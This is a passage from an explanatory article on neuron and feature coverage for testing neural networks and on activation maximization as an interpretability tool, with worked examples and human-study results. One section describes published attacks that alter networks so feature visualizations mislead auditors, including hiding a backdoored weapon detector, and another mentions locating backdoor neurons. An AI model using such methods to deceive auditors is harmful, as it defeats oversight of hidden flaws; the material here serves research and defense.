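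This is a serious limitation for testing, because ordinary tests often miss rare situations. When a feature is missing, the model may still have the concept, since several broader features can represent it together. But a coverage measure that counts features one at a time won't show whether any test has combined them, as with the nose and the color red in DeepXplore's clown example.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many features autoencoders miss, using artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features, some common and some very rare, and mixed about 20 of them into each activation. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Yet all four types reconstructed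 the activations about equally well, accounting for 71 percent of the variance, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a complete list of features.

The features also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only about 30 percent of their features. A test set might have a similar coverage percentage with either one, but the lists of uncovered features would differ, and so would the tests that someone wrote to cover them.

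Bohacek and colleagues compared autoencoders from two models and found similar overall distributions and broadly similar themes, but the individual features didn't match one to one. Feature coverage may therefore be more reliable for broad topics than for single features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an early language model, to find out which features reappear across training runs. Stable features, which reappeared in nearly every run, carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features more often responded to surface details such as particular strings of letters, and removing them had little effect.

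A tester could therefore count only stable features to make the results more reproducible. But the stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens, compared with 0.18 percent for the unstable ones, so leaving out the unstable features would make the measure even less sensitive to rare inputs.

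## Why the analogy with code coverage holds or fails, premise by premise

The argument for neuron coverage takes over five premises that are roughly true of ordinary programs:

1. A test either exercises a part of the system or doesn't.
2. A fault sits in a particular part and stays hidden until a test exercises that part.
3. Parts that no test has exercised point to behavior that the testers have neglected.
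4. Each newly exercised part brings a search closer to a failure.
5. The parts being counted mean something in terms of what the system does.

Using coverage to guide a search depends mainly on the premise that new coverage leads toward failures, while using it to grade a finished test set depends on the other four premises.

### Exercised or not

Each line of a program either runs or doesn't. If a test takes one branch of an "if" statement, the computer doesn't execute the other, and the recording code can log this without anyone having to choose a setting.

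A dense network calculates every neuron's activation on every input, so "covered" only means that the activation passed a threshold the tester picked. With a threshold of 0.2, an activation of 0.21 covers a neuron and one of 0.19 doesn't, although the two have nearly the same effect on the next layer.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* agrees that thresholds divide a neuron's output artificially, but points out that they guarantee that coverage never falls as tests are added. Neural coverage (NLC) has no threshold, and in the paper's experiments its value dropped by up to 10.42 percent when the order of the tests changed.

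Some cutoffs are also less arbitrary than others. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the examined activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the highest or lowest 3 percent of their usual values. A tester who placed two cutoffs at those points for each neuron would at least be counting activations that influence the model.

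That model is a mixture of experts. It divides the neurons of each feed-forward layer into groups, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The others don't run, so a tester can record which experts ran without choosing a threshold. But the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is in this model than in two others. A tester would therefore learn little from an unused expert about which topics the tests have missed.

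### On-off patterns and linear regions

A ReLU neuron is an exact switch, because it outputs either zero or its weighted sum. An input's activation pattern is the list of neurons it turns on. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compares these patterns to the execution paths of a program. The comparison is good because all inputs with the same pattern go through the same linear function.

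A small invented network shows how this works. It takes two numbers, *x* and *y*, and has three neurons:

*a*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*a*₂ = max(0, *y*)

*a*₃ = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

output = *a*₁ + *a*₂ − *a*₃

| Neurons that are on | Example input | Formula for the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, −1) | *x* |
| 2 | (−1, 0.5) | *y* |
| 1 and 2 | (0.3, 0.3) | *x* + *y* |
| 1 and 3 | (3, −1) | 1 − *y* |
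| 2 and 3 | (−1, 3) | 1 − *x* |
| All three | (2, 2) | 1 |

Neuron 3 can't be on alone, because *x* + *y* can't exceed 1 when neither is positive. The single test (2, 2) activates all three neurons, so it achieves 100 percent neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 but exercises only one of the seven formulas.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of inputs that share an activation pattern an activation region. These regions are convex, so if two inputs have the same pattern, every input on the straight line between them has it too. A linear region is a connected area where the network computes one linear function. It can contain several activation regions, for example when a whole layer is off and the states of earlier neurons no longer matter. Researchers have often confused the two. *The Computational Complexity of Counting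 Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) finds six definitions of "linear region" in common use, some of which led to inconsistencies in earlier work.

For a network with *n* inputs and one layer of *m* neurons, whose weights have no special alignment, the number of activation regions is:

C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *n*)

Here C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* neurons out of *m*. Three neurons and two inputs give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as in the table. Ten neurons and two inputs give 1 + 10 + 45 = 56.

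Two tests are enough to cover every neuron in such a layer, however many there are. The first is an input very far from zero in almost any direction, and the second is the same input with all signs reversed. The biases hardly matter at that distance, and reversing the signs reverses each weighted sum, so every neuron is on for exactly one of the two tests. With ten neurons and two input values, 54 of the 56 patterns remain untried. When a network has at least as many input values as neurons, all 2ᵐ patterns occur. A layer of 100 neurons that reads 784 pixels therefore has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns, and two tests can still cover every neuron. The counts are for pixel values of any size, so ordinary images reach fewer patterns.

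Deep networks have fewer activation patterns, and so fewer regions of input space with distinct patterns, than their size permits. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the average number of regions in a given volume grows at most like the number of neurons raised to the power *n*, the input dimension, regardless of depth. They also counted the regions in two-dimensional slices through the input space of MNIST digits. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons and changed little during training. For a network with three layers of 20 neurons, that is about 1,800 regions per slice, whereas 60 neurons that can each be on or off have about 10¹⁸ possible combinations. But a slice is a tiny part of the 784-dimensional input space, and no test set could cover every region in the full space.

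Counting the patterns that tests reach is easy, but the count is nearly useless for ordinary data. He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, found that almost every region contained at most one training example. The number of patterns is then close to the number of tests, as with top-*k* patterns in VGG-19. The result didn't hold for random inputs, which in a small digit classifier produced fewer than one pattern for every five inputs.

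The patterns do carry information. He and colleagues classified MNIST digits using only the on-off patterns of five networks, comparing each pattern with the most similar known ones, and reached 98.6 to 99.5 percent accuracy. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) cites evidence that networks often classify inputs from large linear regions correctly and inputs from small ones incorrectly. A tester could use region size to choose which inputs to check by hand, without trying to cover all the regions.

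### Where a fault sits

A mistyped line in a program has no effect until it runs, so a test must run the line to expose the mistake. Running it may not be enough, as the fuzzing experiments with mutants showed.

In the three-neuron network, suppose the output should never exceed 1. The test (2, 2) covers all three neurons and gives the correct output, 1. The input (3, −1) wrongly gives 2, but it activates only neurons 1 and 3, which the first test already covered. The failure comes from neurons 1 and 3 being active while neuron 2 is inactive, a combination the first test didn't exercise.

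No single weight is clearly the mistake, either. Lowering the output's weight on *a*₁ from 1 to 2/3 corrects the answer for (3, −1), but it also changes the answer for (2, 2) from 1 to 1/3.

Training tends to spread a labeling error across many weights. The gradient for a weight is the sending neuron's activation multiplied by how much the loss changes with the receiving neuron's weighted sum. A mislabeled image therefore changes nearly every weight that connects two active neurons. If 50 active neurons feed 40 active ones, one bad label can change 2,000 weights in that layer. The 9s that Pei and colleagues mislabeled as 1s would have affected weights throughout the network.

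A possible reply is that testers can still find the neurons most involved in failures. In ordinary software, one common score compares the tests that run a part with the tests that fail:

suspicion = (failing tests that run the part) / √(all failing tests × all tests that run the part)

Suppose 10 tests fail and 90 pass. A line that all 10 failing tests and two passing tests execute scores 10/√(10 × 12) = 0.91, while a line that every test executes scores 10/√(10 × 100) = 0.32. The same formula works for neurons if we count the tests on which a neuron exceeds its activation threshold. A neuron that does so on eight of the failing tests and 32 of the passing ones scores 8/√(10 × 40) = 0.40.

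A neuron may get a high score only because it responds to something difficult images have in common, such as thin strokes. Nourbakhsh and colleagues similarly found that features in language models predicted wrong answers fairly well, but changing the features rarely corrected the answers.

Other criteria select important neurons rather than suspicious ones. Importance-driven coverage, path coverage and LidSA all do this. LidSA, a variant of surprise adequacy, traces how much each neuron contributes to the output and uses only those that contribute most. Selecting neurons this way avoids counting ones that hardly affect the answer. But the neurons that matter most for a wrong answer can also matter for right ones, in which case ordinary tests will have covered them already.

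Some behavior in language models can be localized to a small number of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a grammar benchmark. Facts seem to be less concentrated. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

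An ordinary prediction also depends on many neurons, and the number grows with model size. For 23 open models, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9 percent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

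Backdoors look like the most favorable case for coverage, because a neuron that responds only to the attacker's trigger would stay uncovered until a test included the trigger. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) located neurons behind backdoors and other trained behaviors by comparing each neuron in a further-trained model with its counterpart in the original. But it also found that further training reuses functions that neurons already had, so ordinary text may well activate the neurons involved.

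So even when a fault has a known location, finding it doesn't necessarily require a test that activates its neurons for the first time. Testers can instead compare the network with a clean copy, which requires no measure of coverage, but most don't have one.

### What uncovered parts reveal

A programmer can use a list of unexecuted lines as a to-do list, because each line is certainly untested and the surrounding code usually shows what input would reach it.

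Neuron coverage often produces no such list because it gets close to 100 percent after only a few inputs, as in the experiments where 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming needed only two inputs to reach 100 percent on LeNet-1 at a threshold of 0, because most of its neurons are active on most images.

Simple probability explains much of this. If each neuron has a chance *p* of being active on a random input, the expected coverage after *k* independent inputs is:

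1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An average MNIST image activated 84 of LeNet-5's 268 neurons in DeepXplore's experiment, so *p* is about 0.31. At that rate, ten images would cover about 98 percent of the neurons. Real coverage rises more slowly because some neurons respond to far fewer images than others. In Sekhon and Fleming's tests, ten random inputs covered an average of only 30.5 percent across three digit classifiers, so the 25-input figure isn't a general rule.

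The cutoffs suggested by the work of Tigges and colleagues have the same weakness. If a neuron counts as covered when its activation is in its highest or lowest 3 percent, *p* is 0.06 for each token. A hundred independent tokens would cover 99.8 percent of the neurons. Neighboring tokens in a text are related, so reaching that coverage would take more than a hundred tokens, but a few pages of varied text would probably be enough.

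A tester can delay saturation by raising the threshold, but the neurons that remain uncovered may not mean that the tests missed any behavior. He and colleagues cite a finding that a large proportion of ReLU neurons in a trained network are either on for every training example or off for all of them. The first test covers the neurons that are always on, while those that are always off stay uncovered however varied the tests are, much like unreachable code.

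Sekhon and Fleming proposed a stricter criterion to leave more room for coverage to rise. For two neurons in one layer and one in the next, it requires the tests to produce all four on-off combinations for each pair among the three. Ten random inputs covered 8.9 percent. After a guided search with 550 inputs, coverage was 31 percent, compared with 98.5 percent for plain neuron coverage. The networks disagreed on 483 of the 550 inputs, but the search also targeted disagreements, so they can't be attributed to the criterion.

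LeNet-5 has 651,720 of these triplets. A tester who learns that two neurons have never been off together still doesn't know what kind of digit to write next. Learned features can help because they have readable descriptions, and measures such as Feature Activation Coverage can also leave out features unrelated to the task. With a better unit, a list of uncovered parts can therefore be useful again, provided coverage of that unit doesn't saturate too.

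### Whether new coverage leads toward a failure

In the four-byte program, an input had to pass every earlier check to reach the crash. Each gain in coverage was therefore a necessary step, and the fuzzer kept the input that produced it for later attempts.

A wrong answer from a classifier rarely requires such stages. As Sun, Wu and colleagues note, searches for adversarial examples mainly follow the gradient. Within one linear region, the distance to a wrong answer is even easy to calculate. Suppose a network's raw output for "4" is 3 higher than its output for "9", and the gradient of this difference has entries with an average size of 0.05 across 784 pixels. Moving every pixel by ε in the worst direction reduces the lead by:

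ε × 784 × 0.05 = 39.2ε

The answer changes when ε reaches about 0.077, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the region extends that far, the failing image has the same activation pattern as the seed. A fuzzer that counts neurons, pairs of neurons or whole patterns would register no new coverage between the seed and that image.

Regions around real images are usually small, so the path is more likely to cross many of them. But a harmless change of the same size would cross many regions too. A fuzzer that keeps every new pattern would keep nearly every altered image, whether or not it was closer to a failure. The experiments fit this account. Gradient attacks on image classifiers still succeeded when Yan, Tao and colleagues limited the rise in coverage. In language models, changes that caused errors raised coverage barely more than harmless noise did.

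The case for coverage is stronger when the tester has no gradient or doesn't know what to aim for. TensorFuzz found numerical errors that a random search missed, and its distance rule can preserve intermediate inputs that lead toward such errors. Suppose the tester records a classifier's raw outputs, and an overflow occurs when one reaches 89. The fuzzer keeps an image that raises the largest output from 20 to 40, then one that raises it to 60, and so on. Following the gradient could raise the output faster, but only if the tester already suspected that large outputs could cause errors.

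So whether this premise holds depends more on the kind of failure than on the unit counted. It can hold for an overflow that builds up gradually. It fails for most misclassified images, and counting different units wouldn't change that.

### Whether a neuron stands for one thing

Programmers write each statement for a purpose. If no test has run a function that issues refunds, the tester knows which behavior to try.

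Many neurons seemed to have no such purpose. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It argued that neurons aren't a natural unit for human understanding.

Superposition, in which features share neurons, became the leading explanation. As an invented example, suppose two neurons represent three features:

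| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 0 | 1 |
| Tree bark | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0.5, one picture of a tree trunk covers both neurons, even though no test image has contained wheels or whiskers. A picture with both wheels and whiskers gives activations of (1, 1), which point in the same direction as those for tree bark, so later layers could respond to it as a tree. This encoding works only if wheels and whiskers rarely appear together.

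In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements in network design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

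Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. By contrast, a 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay's view a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job.

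Other work from 2026 broadly supports this. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single or dominant role, though some are genuinely polysemantic. A second model, given a written description of a neuron, could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as sparse autoencoder features, which weakens one reason for preferring the autoencoders.

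Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to a model's output. In Part 1, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel.

That neuron has a clear meaning but is a poor unit for coverage. A question about the Gospel covers it, so the tester can't tell from its coverage that questions about password cracking are missing. Its contribution in these cases also comes from negative activations, so neither question would cover it under a criterion that counts only values above a positive threshold.

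Neuron coverage can miss gaps in testing even when a neuron's uses are closely related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". A test with "diy" would cover this neuron without testing the phrase. Neurons are therefore more meaningful than critics of neuron coverage had reason to think in 2018, but a tester needs to know the range of inputs that activate each one, which a yes-or-no count doesn't record.

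### How far a better unit could go

Suppose researchers had a complete list of a network's features, including rare ones, with an accurate description of each, and every feature was either on or off. Testers could then measure coverage without choosing an arbitrary threshold, and they could use the description of each uncovered feature to decide what kind of input to add. Sparse autoencoders are an imperfect step in this direction, since most of their features are exactly zero on any given token.

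Even with a perfect list of features, tests could cover every feature and still miss a fault. In DeepXplore's clown example, the mistake would lie in how later layers combine "nose" and "red", and separate pictures would already have covered those two features. Measuring coverage of combinations could reveal this mistake, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, most of them harmless or impossible.

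Activating a new feature also wouldn't necessarily bring the search closer to a wrong answer. Adding snow to a picture of a cat activates the "snow" feature, but this helps only if the network handles cats in snow badly, which the tester doesn't know until the network gets such a picture wrong.

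## Activation maximization: finding what a unit responds to

A list of uncovered neurons or features helps a tester only if they know what each one responds to. One way to find out is activation maximization, which searches for the input that makes a chosen unit of the network respond most strongly. A unit can be a single neuron, a whole grid of neurons in a convolutional layer, a learned feature or one of the network's outputs.

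If *s*(*x*) is the unit's activation on input *x*, the search looks for the input that maximizes:

*s*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

The penalty *R*(*x*) is large for unnatural inputs, and λ sets its weight. When the inputs are images, researchers usually call the method feature visualization.

### Why following the gradient produces noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace the core idea to Dumitru Erhan and colleagues, who introduced it in 2009 with hardly any penalty. For an image network, the basic procedure is:

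1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and record the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel.
4. Multiply the gradient by a small step size, add it to the image, and return any pixel that has left the allowed range to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation stops rising or the steps run out.

For an output unit, the researcher can maximize either its raw output or its probability, which is computed from the raw outputs of all the classes. Suppose the only classes are "dog" and "cat", and both have raw outputs of 2, so each has a probability of 50 percent. Lowering "cat" to −2 raises the probability of "dog" to 98 percent without making the image any more like a dog. Olah and colleagues got better images by maximizing raw outputs, though they aren't sure this is why.

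Without a penalty, the procedure usually produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns. An invented neuron shows how this can happen. It reads a row of six pixels, each between −1 (black) and 1 (white), with weights of 2, −1, 2, −2, 1 and −2.

| Row of pixels | Activation | Total variation | Activation minus total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge: 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Partly striped: 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
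| Striped: 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Neighboring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so this neuron mostly detects edges between light and dark areas. But gradient ascent raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights until it produces the stripes, which almost never occur in a photograph.

Real networks are more complicated, and Olah and colleagues don't fully understand where the noise comes from. They think an important part of it comes from layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighboring ones, because these layers leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The patterns also seem closely related to adversarial examples.

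### Ways to keep the image natural

The simplest remedy is to penalize fine detail. The penalty in the table, total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. With λ = 1, the edge gets the highest score of any possible row. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real detail, so they could hide the fact that a unit detects fine stripes, such as those in a fabric.

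With random shifts, the program moves, rotates or rescales the image a little before each step, so only patterns that survive such changes keep their high activation. If the striped row moves by one pixel, every value changes sign and the neuron's weighted sum drops from 10 to −10, but the edge still gives 2 after a move of one pixel in either direction. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rotated them by up to 5 degrees, rescaled them by up to 5 percent, and then shifted them again by up to 8 pixels.

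They also made the search adjust the strengths of waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that make up large light and dark areas to narrow ones that make up fine detail. The adjustments are scaled so that broad waves change more easily. This changes the path the search takes, and therefore where it is likely to end up, but not which image has the highest activation.

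These methods worked on older networks but less well on deeper ones. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that images made this way for a vision transformer had far more fine detail than photographs do. Its method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave that makes up the image at that wave's average strength in real photographs. The search can change only the waves' phases, which determine where their peaks fall and which people mainly rely on to recognize objects.

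Fel and colleagues showed the images to six other classifiers. Among images made for the vision transformer, these classifiers recognized the intended class in 48 to 84 percent of MACO's and 25 to 62 percent of the older method's. But natural-looking images don't produce the strongest activations. In a related network, removing MACO's random crops and noise raised the average raw output from 5.1 to 11.7 but made the images less like photographs of their class.

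The strongest remedy is a generative model, which DeepWalk also uses to make its tests. Anh Nguyen and colleagues used one in 2016. The search adjusts the model's input numbers, *z*, instead of the pixels to maximize *s*(*G*(*z*)), where *G* is the generator. The results look the most like photographs, but it is hard to tell which details the unit responds to and which the generator added. If all the dogs in a generator's training images were on grass, its image for a unit that detects dogs will probably include grass.

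### Searching for text

Text is harder to optimize than an image because a pixel can become slightly brighter, while a token can only be replaced with a different token. A language model converts each token to a list of numbers, its embedding, and gradient ascent can adjust those numbers. But the result usually isn't the embedding of any real token, and replacing it with the nearest one can greatly reduce the activation. Trying every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.

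*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) therefore searches over the tokens themselves with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of prompts, alters them and selects the best. A prompt chosen only for its activation would be gibberish, so the score includes a penalty:

score = activation − λ × (average of −ln *p* over the prompt's tokens)

Here *p* is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is low for fluent text.

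Each member of the population uses a different λ. Suppose prompt A has activation 10 and cross-entropy 8, while prompt B has activation 6 and cross-entropy 3. With λ = 0.5, A scores higher, 6 to 4.5. With λ = 1, B scores higher, 3 to 2. The search keeps both, so the researcher gets a range of prompts and doesn't have to choose λ in advance. Measuring fluency with larger models produced prompts that people found easier to understand, but needed more computation. As with an image generator, the model that measures fluency also influences the result.

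### Synthesized inputs or examples from a dataset

A researcher can also run the network on a large dataset and look at the inputs that activate a unit most. These examples are real, but they can't always show which part of an image matters. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs of dogs don't show whether a unit responds to the eyes or the whole face. Olah and colleagues consider this the main reason to synthesize images, since a search can leave out whatever doesn't raise the activation. Dataset examples also can't show how a unit responds to something that isn't in the dataset.

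A single synthesized image can also make a unit seem more specific than it is. For one unit in Inception v1, a single search produced what looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, adding a term to the score that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had curves in the opposite direction. The unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this and included a spoon with a similar color and texture.

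The same method showed that another unit responds to two kinds of animal faces and also to car bodies. A single synthesized image could easily have shown only one of these. However, the extra term can also make images differ in ways that have nothing to do with the unit, for instance by adding eyes.

Both approaches usually concentrate on the strongest responses. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on cat faces and 7 on cars. A search will probably end with a cat face, and the nine strongest dataset examples may all be cats. The researcher would miss the cars, although they may account for most of the unit's effect on the network's answers if cars are more common than cats. With dataset examples, the researcher can also sample images with moderate activations, which a search for the maximum doesn't allow.

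### Do the images help people predict a unit's response?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this in two laboratory experiments with 10 and 23 participants. Participants saw some reference images that activated a unit in Inception v1 very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images came from Olah and colleagues' method in one condition and were photographs from a dataset in another.

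In the first experiment, participants were right 82 percent of the time with synthesized images and 92 percent with photographs. Without reference images, they were right close to 50 percent of the time, which is the chance level. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesized images. In the second experiment, the difference in accuracy was larger, with 72 percent for synthesized images and 91 percent for photographs. Experts did no better than other participants, and choosing units that earlier researchers had considered easy to interpret made no significant difference.

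One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. This is reasonable for ordinary use, but someone looking for unusual failures may also care about inputs that no dataset contains, which the experiment doesn't cover.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthesized images show what causes a unit to respond. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants, 50 for each kind of reference image, had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

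They were right about 67 percent of the time with synthesized images, 66 to 67 percent with photographs and other kinds of reference images, and 60 percent with no reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have been right about 63 percent of the time, so the images helped, but only slightly more than this simple rule would have. If synthesized images isolate causes better than photographs, they should have had a clearer advantage on this task.

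Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the comparison to nine networks in a much larger experiment, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units and kept 76,000 after quality checks. Photographs helped more than synthesized images in every network, including one trained to resist adversarial examples, whose synthesized images were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary version.

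For two of the networks, they also made the task harder by asking participants to recognize a photograph at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the most strongly activating one in the dataset. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthesized images and also dropped sharply with photographs. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 percent of the dataset does, so extreme examples of either kind give people a poor idea of how a unit behaves most of the time.

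The forced choice between two images is flawed because participants can beat chance without seeing strongly activating references. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task but replaced those references with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants were still right 60 percent of the time for one network and 53.6 percent for another. They could use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer.

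This makes comparisons between networks unreliable, but it probably doesn't explain the advantage of photographs over synthesized images. Borowski and colleagues also tested a version without weakly activating references. Participants shown a single strongly activating image were right 73 percent of the time when it was a photograph and about 65 percent of the time when it was synthesized.

### Networks altered to mislead

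A search for the image that maximizes a unit's response mostly passes through images unlike any photograph, so someone can change how the network responds to those images while barely changing its behavior on photographs.

Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, describe two earlier attacks of this kind by Robert Geirhos and colleagues. The first adds a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthesized images. The altered unit gives the original unit's activation for photographs, but for synthesized images it gives the activation of a different unit, built to produce whatever picture the attacker wants. Visualizing the altered unit therefore produces that picture instead of showing what the unit responds to in photographs.

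The second attack adds computation to a layer of ResNet-50. The added computation outputs zero or nearly zero on photographs but a very large value during a search. It relies on the fact that synthesized images usually produce stronger activations than photographs do. For example, if a quantity never exceeds 8 on photographs, the attacker can add max(0, quantity − 10) to the unit. This adds nothing on photographs, but it adds 40 when a search pushes the quantity to 50.

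Both attacks show that a network can process synthesized and natural images quite differently, so a unit's response to one may not predict its response to the other. They don't establish how much the processing differs in unaltered networks. The fine detail that Fel and colleagues found in images from the older method gives some reason to expect a difference in unaltered networks too.

These two attacks add parts to the network, which an auditor who inspects its design could notice. Bareeva and colleagues found a way to avoid this by retraining the existing weights. Their attack creates a path from the usual starting images to a chosen target image. Along this path, the gradient always points at the target:

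gradient = γ × (target − current image)

Each step of size ε then reduces the remaining distance by the fraction εγ. If εγ is 0.1, about 0.5 percent of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second term in the training keeps the network's activations on real images close to their original values.

In one test, the team altered ResNet-50's output unit for "wolf spider" so that its visualization took on features of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The network's accuracy fell only from 76.1 to 75.1 percent, and the unit still recognized wolf spiders as well as before. In another, they took a weapon detector deliberately trained to label assault rifles as harmless and made the visualization of its assault-rifle feature resemble a penguin. An auditor who relied on the visualization would have missed the problem. The attack was also easier to hide in larger networks. Among a group of small image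 classifiers, it reduced accuracy by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest versions and by only 2 to 5 in the widest.

Dataset examples exposed both manipulations. Of the 100 images that most strongly activated the wolf-spider unit, about 72 were the same before and after the attack. For the assault-rifle feature, about 91 were the same, and none of the top 100 showed a penguin. But Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, showed that an attacker can manipulate a network to change the interpretation even when the inputs come from a dataset rather than a search.

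Attacks require someone with access to the weights and a reason to deceive, so most researchers studying their own networks needn't worry about them. They matter more in audits, where the developer may have something to hide.

### What defenders of the method reply

Olah and colleagues expected visualizations to be one of several tools, and they recommended checking them against dataset examples. Bareeva and colleagues propose the same check as a defense.

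Fel and colleagues accept that photographs were more useful in the earlier experiments. They attribute this to the synthesized images being unrealistic and to people using them on their own. To test their own images, they ran a version of the task with covered patches, with 174 participants and units from the output layers of three networks. Participants did significantly better with MACO's images than with images from the older method. The older method's images didn't help significantly more than having no images.

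This supports the first part of their reply, since better images did help more. But no group saw photographs, so the study can't show whether MACO's images help as much as photographs do. The concern about using images in isolation was partly addressed by the 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, which included a condition that combined five photographs with four synthesized images. Participants did no better with this mixture than with photographs alone, although the synthesized images came from the older method.

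Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that realism can be a disadvantage. If a unit responds to something unnatural, such as an artifact that the network has wrongly learned to rely on, an image restricted to natural patterns may not show it. Images synthesized with fewer restrictions can reveal such responses, though they are harder to interpret.

### How researchers use it now

Vision researchers now often apply the method to features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and show the synthesized image alongside other evidence. For each feature, Colin and colleagues gave participants one MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. Participants then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words. The team analyzed 13,400 responses from 377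 people about six vision transformers.

On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score for clicking ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for an older network trained on labeled images. But participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features. People can think they understand a unit when they don't, even with several kinds of evidence. The study didn't test how much the MACO image contributed.

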